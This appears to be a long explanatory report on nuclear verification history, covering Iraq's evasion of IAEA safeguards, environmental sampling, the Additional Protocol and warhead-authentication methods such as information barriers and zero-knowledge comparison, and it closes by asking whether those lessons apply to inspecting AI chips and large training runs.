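The enrichment plant at Tarmiya had not yet produced much. It had 8 of a planned 70 separators running, and Iraq declared that it had produced a total of about 600 grams of uranium there, enriched to an average of only 4 percent. At full capacity the plant could have made enough for one or two bombs a year, but the inspectors did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 separators work as designed.

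Iraq also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so this was about 40 times the amount safeguards were meant to detect. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate rock. The accounts at Tuwaitha had shown no shortfall because this uranium had never been recorded in them.

### Late equipment and misdirected equipment

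The X-ray machine at Votkinsk was late, but it was designed for a violation the Soviet Union might plausibly have tried there, and it worked once both sides accepted it. Material accounting in Iraq was ready on time, but it was designed to detect the diversion of declared material, while Iraq's main weapons effort relied on undeclared uranium and plants. Planners can distinguish these failures by asking what another year of work on the same method would have achieved. More work produced a usable scanner at Votkinsk, but in Iraq it might have produced only better scales and more visits to the same quarter of the site.

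Misdirected monitoring is also harder for the people involved to notice than missing equipment. Everyone at Votkinsk knew the scanner was missing, but satisfactory inspections in Iraq looked like evidence that the country was keeping its promises. An inspection system for AI chips that covered only declared data centers could create the same false confidence.

Still, accounting probably did some good. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no case of a government trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant covered by one of these agreements. Iraq did cheat on a small scale at Tuwaitha, secretly separating about 3 grams of plutonium from fuel it had made itself and another 3 from fuel the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. But it sought most of its bomb material by an expensive route away from the inspectors. If safeguards on known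 material had been weak, it could have taken an easier one.

### Reading the dust

No nuclear plant can contain every trace of the material it handles. Inspectors look for these traces through environmental sampling. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, or collect soil, water or vegetation, and send the samples to a laboratory. By the mid-1990s, laboratories could identify uranium and plutonium in amounts below a billionth of a gram. If a plant is supposed to enrich uranium to 5 percent and a speck of dust contains uranium enriched to 60 percent, the operator has to explain the difference. Analysts can measure the whole sample, which averages the particles together, or examine single particles, which is more sensitive but considerably more expensive.

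In Iraq, IAEA inspectors found uranium so depleted of uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought such samples played a key part in exposing Iraq's cover stories. A former IAEA official interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a US national laboratory, describes a more limited role for them, mainly linking equipment that inspectors dug up in the desert to the buildings it came from. The defector and the photographs of the trucks had already revealed much of the program.

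North Korea provided a clearer demonstration in 1992, when it let inspectors take swipe samples while they checked its first declaration. The particles they collected included plutonium unlike any that North Korea had declared, and suggested that it had separated plutonium three times, though it had admitted doing so only once.

The use of sampling in Iraq still did not persuade the IAEA's board to accept it as a routine measure, because the board regarded Iraq as a disarmament mission for the Security Council. But the 1971 agreement allowed inspectors to use new objective methods once someone had shown that they were technically feasible. To show this, the IAEA tested sampling in and around about a dozen nuclear facilities, with help from roughly as many countries. The United States contributed $6 million to $8 million over three years. In most cases the samples confirmed what the operators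 had declared, sometimes even when taken several kilometers away.

IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's work. That may be true of the work at Tuwaitha, but Iraq might have moved it elsewhere if it had known that inspectors would take samples. Moving would have cost money and perhaps made the program easier for satellites to spot. Finding a plant at an unknown location is much harder than detecting work at a known site. Monitoring the air over a whole country would take many stations and constant laboratory work, and a small plant with good filters might still escape detection.

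### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

The sampling trials were part of Programme 93+2, which the IAEA started in 1993 to find ways to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency had recently gained practical experience in South Africa, which had voluntarily given up its nuclear weapons and, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, let inspectors go anywhere at any time to reconstruct what it had done.

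IAEA lawyers divided the proposals into measures that existing agreements already allowed and measures that needed new legal authority. Existing agreements allowed sampling at places inspectors could already visit. In June 1995 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told the board that he would go ahead with the measures already allowed, and the board took note. Inspectors began taking routine swipe samples in 1996. Turning sampling into a standard tool took only about three years, mainly because the laboratory methods existed before the program started.

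The second group took longer. The IAEA spent a year discussing drafts with governments, but many delegations were unprepared when formal negotiations opened in July 1996, and the session broke down. Another round in October went badly. The American and German governments then worked out compromises between themselves, and the board approved the Model Additional Protocol on May 15, 1997, six years after the first inspectors reached Tarmiya.

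Besides its nuclear material, a government that adopts the protocol must tell the IAEA about uranium mines, other buildings on nuclear sites, certain research, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can generally visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples at other locations, but a government that cannot provide access may offer an alternative, such as a neighboring site.

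Some proposals were dropped, including one by IAEA staff that governments report a long list of equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Purchases of such equipment might have revealed Iraq's plans. Western European governments objected that the requirement would interfere with free trade inside the European Union and lead to ever more reporting. The official PNNL interviewed still considered the lack of such reporting the most important gap to close. He also doubted Blix's promise, made for political reasons, that the stronger system would eventually cost the IAEA nothing extra.

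The protocol binds only governments that choose to adopt it. Baker lists Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria as countries that built secret nuclear facilities under the older agreements without safeguards revealing them. He knows of no government that has tried to build or operate a secret plant for producing nuclear material while the protocol was in force, but for that reason he considers the protocol nearly untested. Even with the added access, the IAEA does not reach conclusions quickly. In 2021, 132 countries had both agreements in force, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had any undeclared material or activity.

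### Planning for inspectors before construction

The IAEA also wanted earlier notice of new plants. Under the older arrangements, a government did not have to report a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time builders had usually finished most of it. In 1992 the agency's board asked governments for information as soon as they decided to build.

Earlier notice makes it easier to practice safeguards by design, which means planning for inspection while designing the plant. Engineers can leave space and power for cameras, route material past a measuring point, and avoid corners where powder collects. These changes cost little at the design stage, but once a plant is handling plutonium, they may require a shutdown, decontamination and new equipment.

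A fuel plant at Tokai in Japan opened in 1988, and by 1994 about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up as residue inside its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the material. Inspectors could estimate the residue from outside, but a 12 percent error in their estimate would have exceeded a significant quantity. The operator had to spend about $100 million cleaning out the plant and replacing glove boxes to bring the residue below 10 kilograms. Tokai already had modern measuring instruments, so planning for inspection also has to cover the production equipment.

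## 1989–2026: Warhead inspection methods developed without a treaty

The missile treaties limited launchers and missiles, which inspectors could count and measure from outside. A government could obey all those limits and still keep thousands of warheads in storage. If a treaty limited warheads too, inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container holds a genuine nuclear warhead. Otherwise a government could dismantle a mock-up and hide the real warhead.

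Opening the container would show whether it holds a real warhead, but no nuclear-armed government is likely to allow it. The amount, shape and composition of the nuclear material would show how advanced the design is and might help another country build its own. Many experts also think the NPT forbids nuclear-armed members from sharing such details. Since 1989, scientists have built several instruments meant to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. Mayhew and colleagues describe some of them as fairly mature, but no treaty has used any of them.

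### One missile on the Black Sea

By the late 1980s, cruise missiles on ships had become a contentious issue in the START negotiations. Critics of a ban on nuclear-armed ones said it would be hard to verify. The US and Soviet governments agreed in December 1987 to run verification experiments but did not follow through. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had put seismometers in Kazakhstan, instead arranged an experiment with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls hearing later that Gorbachev had ordered the military to provide a warhead over the strong objections of a weapons laboratory's director.

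On July 5, 1989, scientists carried out seven experiments on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed missile aboard. The American team placed a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimeters from the center of the warhead. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which the detector could measure precisely. A KGB officer enforced a 10-minute limit, but the team collected about 24 minutes of data by including the setup and calibration periods. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990), they reported finding uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimated that they could probably have identified both from 4 meters away.

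A Soviet helicopter with neutron detectors found the warhead on the *Slava* from about 70 meters away. Two other Soviet instruments missed it. One, on a ship alongside, could not distinguish the warhead from the radioactivity of the *Slava*'s steel, and the other, on shore, was too far away.

The missile was above deck and unshielded, which made detection easy. Scientists from both countries agreed that shielding or a nearby reactor could make a warhead almost impossible to detect. Their instruments could therefore help confirm that a warhead was where the host said it was, but could not show that a ship had none hidden below deck.

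The two sides also disagreed about whether the experiment had revealed secrets. The American team concluded that less than an hour of measurements from a few positions would not reveal the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore then compared the data with a library of American designs to find the best match. Cochran was told they had identified a two-stage weapon using highly enriched uranium, a disclosure he thought harmless. The data also indicated that the Soviet Union had recovered the uranium from reactor fuel before enriching it. How much a measurement reveals depends partly on what the other side already knows, which the host cannot be sure of.

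In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the top US military officer, wrote to Cochran that without effective verification the United States preferred nonbinding declarations. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev made such declarations, promising to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships. Both countries did so without using any of the instruments tested on the *Slava*.

### Red lights and green lights

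After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than their weapons programs needed. In 1996 they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could make sure this plutonium never returned to weapons. Some of it was still in the form of weapon parts, so its shape and mass were secret. Mayhew (2021) writes in *Verification Is Possible* that the working group soon concluded that ordinary safeguards measurements would reveal too much.

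The group chose attribute measurement, which tests an object for a few agreed properties, and put the instruments behind an information barrier. The equipment had to answer three questions. Did the container hold plutonium? Was the plutonium weapons-grade? Was there more of it than an agreed minimum? An inspection would work roughly as follows:

1. The parties agree on unclassified thresholds, including a minimum mass for each site.
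2. The host places the closed container in a large box that inspectors cannot see into.
3. A gamma-ray detector identifies plutonium and measures the proportions of its isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium contains relatively little plutonium-240.
4. Neutron detectors count how often several neutrons arrive almost together. Such bursts come mainly from plutonium-240 atoms splitting on their own, so analysts can combine their rate with the gamma-ray result to calculate the total mass.
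5. A computer in the box compares the results with the thresholds and turns on a green or red light for each question. The inspectors never see the measurements.

The prototype, known as AVNG, had a secure mode that disabled it if anyone opened it.

The weakness of this method is that the host knows the thresholds. If the minimum is 2 kilograms and a container holds 4, the host could remove 1.9 kilograms and still get three green lights. Raising the minimum to 3.9 kilograms would prevent this, but the inspectors would then know almost exactly how much plutonium the weapon part contains. More tests can make a fake harder to build. A related American prototype also checked whether the plutonium was symmetrical, and failed it if any of eight banks of detectors differed from the average by more than 15 percent. But the parties have to agree on a threshold for each added test, and the inspectors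 learn a little more about the object from each green light.

### Comparing warheads with a template

If inspectors have one warhead they know to be real, they can check whether the others match it instead of choosing thresholds for each property. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher, said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013).

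The inspectors would pick this reference warhead at random from missiles or bombers on active duty, because a government is unlikely to arm its forces with fakes. They would seal it in a container and track it until it reached the inspection site. An instrument would measure it and store the result as a template. The instrument would then measure each of the other warheads in the same way and report only whether that warhead matched the template.

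Matching a warhead to a template, the stored measurement of a reference warhead, provides much stronger evidence than three green lights. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that templates can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show whether the host has removed nuclear material. But a template has to contain enough detail to recognize a particular design, so it is itself highly secret. And if the host substitutes a fake for the reference warhead, every matching fake will pass.

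### Trusting the machine

To help authenticate the machine, inspectors would like to open it, look at its raw data and take it home afterward. The host cannot allow any of this once the machine has measured a secret object. The host will probably also want to keep the machine between visits, when its own engineers could tamper with it.

Mayhew describes what might have happened if the IAEA had supplied the equipment. American or Russian officials would have tested it using methods they would not disclose, and the IAEA would then have had to satisfy itself that they had not altered it. If the officials had rejected the equipment, they might not have explained why or even returned it.

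The working group decided that all three parties should design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together. They could then raise objections while engineers could still change the design. Inspectors would still have to check the equipment at each inspection to confirm that it was the machine they had helped to build.

Random selection can help with those checks. Suppose the inspectors supply ten identical instruments, and the host randomly picks eight to take apart and uses the other two. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a malicious substitution survives as 2/[n(n − 1)], where n is the number supplied, or about 2 percent for ten instruments. The formula applies when the inspectors have rigged two instruments and need both to survive. If a single rigged instrument could leak a secret,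 it would have a 20 percent chance of escaping destruction, so a cautious host would ask for many more instruments.

The inspectors can make a swapped detector easy to notice. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes neutron detectors made of an optically complex material. Before sending a detector to the host, the inspectors shine a laser into it from many angles and record the responses. They can repeat some of these tests later to check that it is the same detector, much as they would have done with the reflective tags developed for START.

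### How the Trilateral Initiative ended

The three parties held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). American and Russian leaders declared the study complete in 2002 but never put its results into practice. The parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay for inspections, or when the IAEA could stop monitoring a batch of plutonium, and they had not developed a method for uranium. By one unofficial estimate, inspections would have cost $10 million a year, so money alone probably did not end the effort. The study did produce a draft legal agreement, and Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that they think governments could still use it.

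American and Russian weapons laboratories kept developing AVNG without the IAEA. Their 2009 demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have to authenticate the machine before using it.

Mayhew thinks the parties could have resolved the remaining disputes with more time, and that the main problem was that political support ended before the technology was ready. The demonstration came thirteen years after the study began. At that pace, engineers would have had to start in 1986 to have a machine ready by 1999, when both governments still supported the idea. A better-funded program might have moved faster, since the laboratories did much of the later work after the official program ended.

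### Inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons

If the United States and Russia inspected each other's warheads without outside inspectors, other countries would have to take their word for the results. Countries that have given up the right to nuclear weapons under the NPT have a particular reason to object. But giving their inspectors access to warheads could spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain.

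In June 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, offered her country as a "disarmament laboratory", as the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* recounts. Britain and Norway then worked together until 2015 on how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could follow the dismantling of a warhead, and they built a prototype information barrier. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The swap kept real secrets out of the exercise, but it did not show whether British security officials would allow the equipment near a real warhead.

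Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States continued the work with joint exercises from 2015 to 2019. The larger International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification began in 2014 and now has more than 25 member countries, some with nuclear weapons and some without. It studies what inspectors would need to do at each stage of a warhead's life. It has mainly produced procedures and trained people, which a future treaty would need as much as detectors. Its members have not had to agree on which measurements a particular host would accept. Mayhew and colleagues urge them to recruit countries that have not joined.

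### A secret that nobody measures

An information barrier hides a secret after a machine has measured it. In 2012 Glaser, with the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston, proposed never recording the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

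Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* applies the idea to a beam of neutrons, which passes through a warhead and strikes an array of bubble detectors behind it. The detectors need no electronics and contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts of the warhead, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of its interior.

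To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand, so that it already contains some bubbles. The host chooses this preload so that

preload + bubbles added through a true warhead = N

N is the count that a detector would show with nothing in the beam, and both sides know it. If N is 1,000, three detectors might give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Detector | Secret preload | Added by true warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
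|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| B | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| C | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 730 | 930 |

The inspectors see only the totals. A true warhead gives a total of about 1,000 at every detector, which they knew in advance, so they learn nothing about its design. Counts vary randomly by about √1,000, or 32. Detector A's total of 1,120 is off by 120, almost four times that amount, and would be very suspicious, while detector C's 930 is off by 70 and might be chance. Inspectors would therefore use many detectors and view the warhead from several directions.

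A dishonest host could prepare a different set of preloads to suit the fake. To guard against this, the host must offer two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the item being compared with it. If the host has prepared one set for each object, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of swapping them and getting totals that do not match. If the inspectors always recognize a mismatch, the host's chance of escaping detection in five rounds with new detectors is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent.

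The host's secrets are safe only if it is honest, because if it presents a fake, the deviations from 1,000 reveal something about how the two objects differ.

### Tests and leaks

Glaser and colleagues first tested the method in a computer simulation, in which they replaced the tungsten rings in a British test object with lead ones. They found that 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the substitution more than 99 percent of the time. The test wrongly rejected 5 percent of genuine objects, which inspectors would have to measure again.

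A laboratory experiment followed in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016). The researchers arranged 2-inch cubes of aluminum and steel under a cover, used seven detectors, and added up ten exposures to reach a total of about 1,200 bubbles. The genuine arrangement gave totals close to that number. They easily detected three fakes, made by rearranging, adding or removing cubes. The evidence was much weaker for a fourth, in which they had replaced one steel cube with an aluminum one. A genuine object would give a result at least that unusual about 1.3 percent of the time.

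Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Imagine that a host presents one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, with a matching set of detectors for each. The one genuine set has a 1-in-10 chance of ending up with the reference warhead, in which case everything looks fine. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the inspectors might still miss 10 percent of the time. The host's chance of escaping is

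0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Repeating the test would reduce it further.

The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one direction and one neutron energy. In a real inspection, the neutron source and the detector temperature would also have to stay steady, because small changes could make a genuine warhead fail the test. Space War's *Cryptographic technique that may have applicability to future nuclear disarmament agreements* lists two practical problems. The host has to store the preloaded detectors in a way that satisfies the inspectors without showing them the preloads, and both sides have to be confident that it is safe to aim a neutron beam at a real warhead.

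Researchers at MIT have tried hiding the secret with a filter instead. The host puts a sheet of nuclear material of undisclosed thickness in the beam and leaves it there while both the reference warhead and the inspected one are measured. Inspectors can compare the two results but infer only the combined contents of warhead and filter. If these add up to 6 kilograms of plutonium, the warhead might contain any amount up to 6. Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) found that a filter with 1 to 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make this upper limit too high to be useful to a spy.

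A related MIT method uses X-rays and reduces each measurement to a single number. One number alone reveals little about the warhead's shape, but inspectors might be allowed to take many measurements. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated 1,030 measurements of simple spheres and reconstructed the layers inside from them. They assumed perfectly round objects with a known center and left out the filter, so they did not defeat the complete system. Their result still gives a host good reason to limit the number of measurements, but inspectors need enough of them to detect a fake.

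Other researchers have made the electronics easier to check. A modern chip can contain millions of components too small for X-rays to resolve, so neither side can be sure that it does only what it should. One proposal is to use computers from the 1980s. Kowitt and colleagues went further and built an information barrier with no software, using about 500 resistors, transistors and other ordinary parts. Only 15 of these handle the raw signal, and each side could X-ray them or take samples apart.

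Their device sorts neutrons by how long they take to reach the detector, which depends on their energy. It counts them in two narrow time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and one in which it does not. The ratio of the two counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises. Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium 0.482, a difference about six times the measurement error. But the researchers tested thin plates instead of warhead parts, used no plutonium, and drew their result from two days on which the neutron source ran steadily. A rigged component could still enter the device during manufacturing or shipping, so the two sides would need rules on where components come from and how to test them.

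### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In the most recent data exchanges under the treaty, the two countries reported a total of 2,893, out of roughly 12,100 warheads worldwide. The treaty did not cover stored warheads or shorter-range weapons, of which US officials think Russia has 1,000 to 2,000. To include these in a new treaty, negotiators would need a way to verify individual warheads.

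A new round of negotiations would start with draft legal text, several working prototypes and published studies of how each method might fail. It is also better to discover a leak like the one in the single-number X-ray method before a treaty depends on that method. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wrote in 2012 that these tools had to be developed immediately to be ready for the next round of negotiations. Fourteen years later no such round has begun, and researchers have used part of the delay to find weaknesses. This is a reasonable case for starting early, and Baker makes a similar one for developing privacy-preserving inspections of AI chips.

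Prototypes become outdated faster than designs. Engineers developed AVNG around 2001, and Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Trilateral Initiative, told Mayhew that the threats it would face had since changed. Replacing old electronics would probably mean certifying and authenticating the machine again. Mayhew and colleagues recommend reviving cooperation between weapons laboratories and training new negotiators to preserve the necessary skills. A UN group of technical experts on disarmament verification is expected to begin work in 2027.

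A larger uncertainty is what governments would accept. Researchers have had to guess how many measurements a host would permit, how long they could last and how much two warheads could differ and still count as a match. Kowitt and colleagues leave several such choices to treaty negotiators. These choices affect how much inspectors learn and how easily a host can cheat, so a method that works in the laboratory could fail once governments set the limits.

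Detecting a warhead in orbit would need different equipment. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) revisits the Black Sea experiment and discusses how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up carries a warhead. The American detector worked on the *Slava* because the scientists could place it within a meter of the warhead.

Governments might also begin by tracking warheads without measuring them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "warhead passport" that a research team demonstrated to the US State Department in 2023. Each country would record the location and status of every warhead, then give the other side a coded fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint would not reveal the record, but it would no longer match if the country later changed the record. The other side could ask to see selected records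 and compare them with inspections or satellite images. A cryptographic proof would also show that each update to the records followed the treaty's rules.

Mayhew and colleagues had 25 diplomats, military experts and officials practice negotiating warhead verification, and most preferred to start with this kind of accounting and add stricter checks later. Nuclear-armed governments would probably accept it more readily too, since no instrument has to come near a warhead. But a passport shows only that a country's records are consistent. If the country listed an empty container as a warhead from the start, its records could remain consistent for years, and inspectors would need a detector to discover that the container was empty.

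## 2019–2026: Whether the arms control lessons carry over to AI chips

An inspector checking a warhead and one checking an AI chip both have to confirm one fact about an object whose owner wants to keep everything else about it secret. In 2023 Baker asked whether governments that had accepted nuclear inspections might also accept inspections of AI chips. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that such inspections might one day cover.

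Baker considered rules on training runs that need thousands of specialized chips. Inspectors would rely on a feature built into each chip, such as a log of its activity that nobody can alter without leaving traces. He expected governments and companies to object that inspections would expose secrets, cost too much and have no basis in existing law or custom. For each objection, he looked for a nuclear agreement that had faced an equal or greater difficulty and still worked.

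He concludes that the objections would shrink to a size governments have handled before if two things were ready in advance. One is a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing what their owners do with them. The other is an initial, incomplete inspection system that governments could easily extend.

### Secrets close to the inspectors

Governments have already disclosed the locations of sites at least as sensitive as data centers. Nearly all of them tell the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their missiles. Governments have also let inspectors get close to secret equipment. During New START inspections, the host opened the front end of a missile but laid a soft cover over the cones that carry the warheads, so inspectors could count the cones without seeing their technical details.

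Baker's argument depends on engineers producing something for chips that works as well as that soft cover. The cover was cheap, and anyone could see that it hid what it was supposed to hide. Information barriers similarly hide sensitive details in radiation measurements of warheads, but no treaty has used one. If checking a chip proves more like measuring a warhead than counting cones, the nuclear record is much less encouraging.

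### What inspections might cost

Baker compared the cost of inspecting chips with what governments already accept from the IAEA:

| Yearly burden | Nuclear safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inspections, or sites to inspect | 2,900 inspections | 100–1,000 large data centers |
| Items examined | about 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 |
| Lost production, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

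The nuclear total for items combines 25,000 seals with an estimated 140,000 items examined during annual inventories. Baker calculated the 140,000 by assuming that inspectors visit 80 percent of 700 facilities and examine 250 items at each.

For chips, he assumed that a serious violation would tie up 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, out of 2.5 billion that could be used. Inspectors would check a random sample of

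n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

chips a year. Here p is the chance of catching the violation, M is the number of chips involved in it, N is the total number of chips, and F is how many times a year inspectors repeat the exercise. For a 90 percent chance of detection, and M much smaller than N, this is roughly

n ≈ 2.3 × F × N / M

Detecting a violation involving 100,000 chips would require about 58,000 checks, and detecting one involving 10,000 would require ten times as many. If a cheater could finish in three months instead of a year, inspectors would have to take the sample four times a year.

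The assumed total of 2.5 billion chips is deliberately high. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. With that total, inspectors could catch a 10,000-chip violation by examining about 4,700 chips a year, so the number of checks is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But as with nuclear material, the calculation covers only items on the inspectors' list.

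The estimates of lost production are also rough. Nuclear power sales make up about 0.4 percent of the world economy, and Baker assumed that inspections stop each plant for two days a year. For chips, he assumed, as an extreme case, that they produce all of the world's economic output and that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. Neither estimate includes the cost of building new features into chips, the computing power those features would use, or stoppages at chip factories. Baker thought that research and narrow rules might keep these burdens acceptable, but he did not estimate them.

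### Starting with an incomplete system

The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards covered only research reactors at first, then expanded to every declared facility, and began to address hidden sites after the failure in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on medium-range missiles before applying them to the long-range missiles they valued more.

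Legal details affected how fast these systems could grow, since the Additional Protocol needed each country's approval and routine swipe sampling did not. Baker therefore recommends giving a first AI verification system flexible powers. The negotiators of the original safeguards worried that flexibility could also be used to weaken inspections, and an AI agreement would carry the same risk.

Iraq's nuclear program came to light before it had produced a bomb, so governments could learn from the failure and repair the safeguards in time. With AI, they might not discover a failure before it causes harm.

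### The agreements that never happened

Baker drew his examples from agreements that governments had signed. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that few such agreements exist because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one country often reveals information it could use against the other in a war or an arms race.

Their mathematical model has one country that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If we leave out the discounting of future benefits, a deal deters cheating when

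[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

In this expression, λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other country can offer for compliance, and a cheater loses it if discovered. G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

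If λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 40, monitoring must have at least a 22 percent chance of exposing the effort in each period. If G doubles to 80 and nothing else changes, the required chance rises to 67 percent.

This sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring country learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two sides could reach a deal however great the temptation to cheat. Their theory therefore implies that most past negotiations had poor prospects, but it gives a strong reason to develop the kind of chip check that Baker wants.

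Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships and did not require inspections, because spies could count the ships during the years they took to build. Britain opposed inspections of its other forces, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq, the office that concealed weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could have helped his enemies overthrow him. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

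During the INF Treaty negotiations in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized that Soviet inspectors would see sensitive work in American factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections that could miss some violations but that both sides found safe enough to accept.

Coe and Vaynman write that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases were therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending better monitoring could have prevented. The INF example suggests that the conflict between openness and security depends partly on how inspections are designed.

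### Where AI chips fit among other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a related idea on 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widespread, they may learn about many things the agreement does not cover.

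Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases:

| | Few, separate uses | Many, widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognize** | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft, artillery and others (16 cases) |
| **Military uses hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons and others (6 cases) | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970 (5 cases) |

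The prospects are best in the top left and worst in the bottom right, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone." The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention. Baker and colleagues point out that it has no formal verification and has been notoriously violated.

Satellites moved from the best group for arms control to the worst in little more than a decade. Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when they could still tell most military and civilian satellites apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much sensitive information.

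The groups in the dataset are too small to separate the effect of technology from everything else that makes governments cooperate. The dataset also doesn't cover AI chips, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They thought most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, and they expect military AI to fall there too.

Whether the arms control lessons carry over to AI chips depends on the rule. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell military from civilian work on identical chips. Under a cap on all very large training runs, they would need to know the size of a run but not its purpose. AI is spreading through much of the economy, but the largest training clusters are in a limited number of buildings.

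Under a cap on the largest runs, chips would therefore most resemble nuclear technology, where governments have accepted intrusive inspections. If the rule later had to cover much smaller clusters, chips would become more like drones and cyber weapons. The history of satellites suggests that governments may not have long to act while verification is easier.

### Three warnings from Daley

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each declares any training run above a certain size and lets the other monitor it. He warns that the information needed to check such a run, such as chip counts and network traffic, could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power or which sites support its armed forces.

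He also warns that better analysis can make monitoring more dangerous to the host. Records that look harmless today might reveal a laboratory's research schedule when someone combines them with satellite images and hiring data. An opponent that keeps the records may learn still more from them years later, using future AI systems.

Daley also warns that no instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept, as the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections showed. Opponents of an AI agreement could cite any imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it.

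He argues that these problems make one another worse. A host that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Critics in the other country then demand more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better analysis might remove some of the doubt, but it also gives the host more to fear, so better monitoring could make agreement harder.

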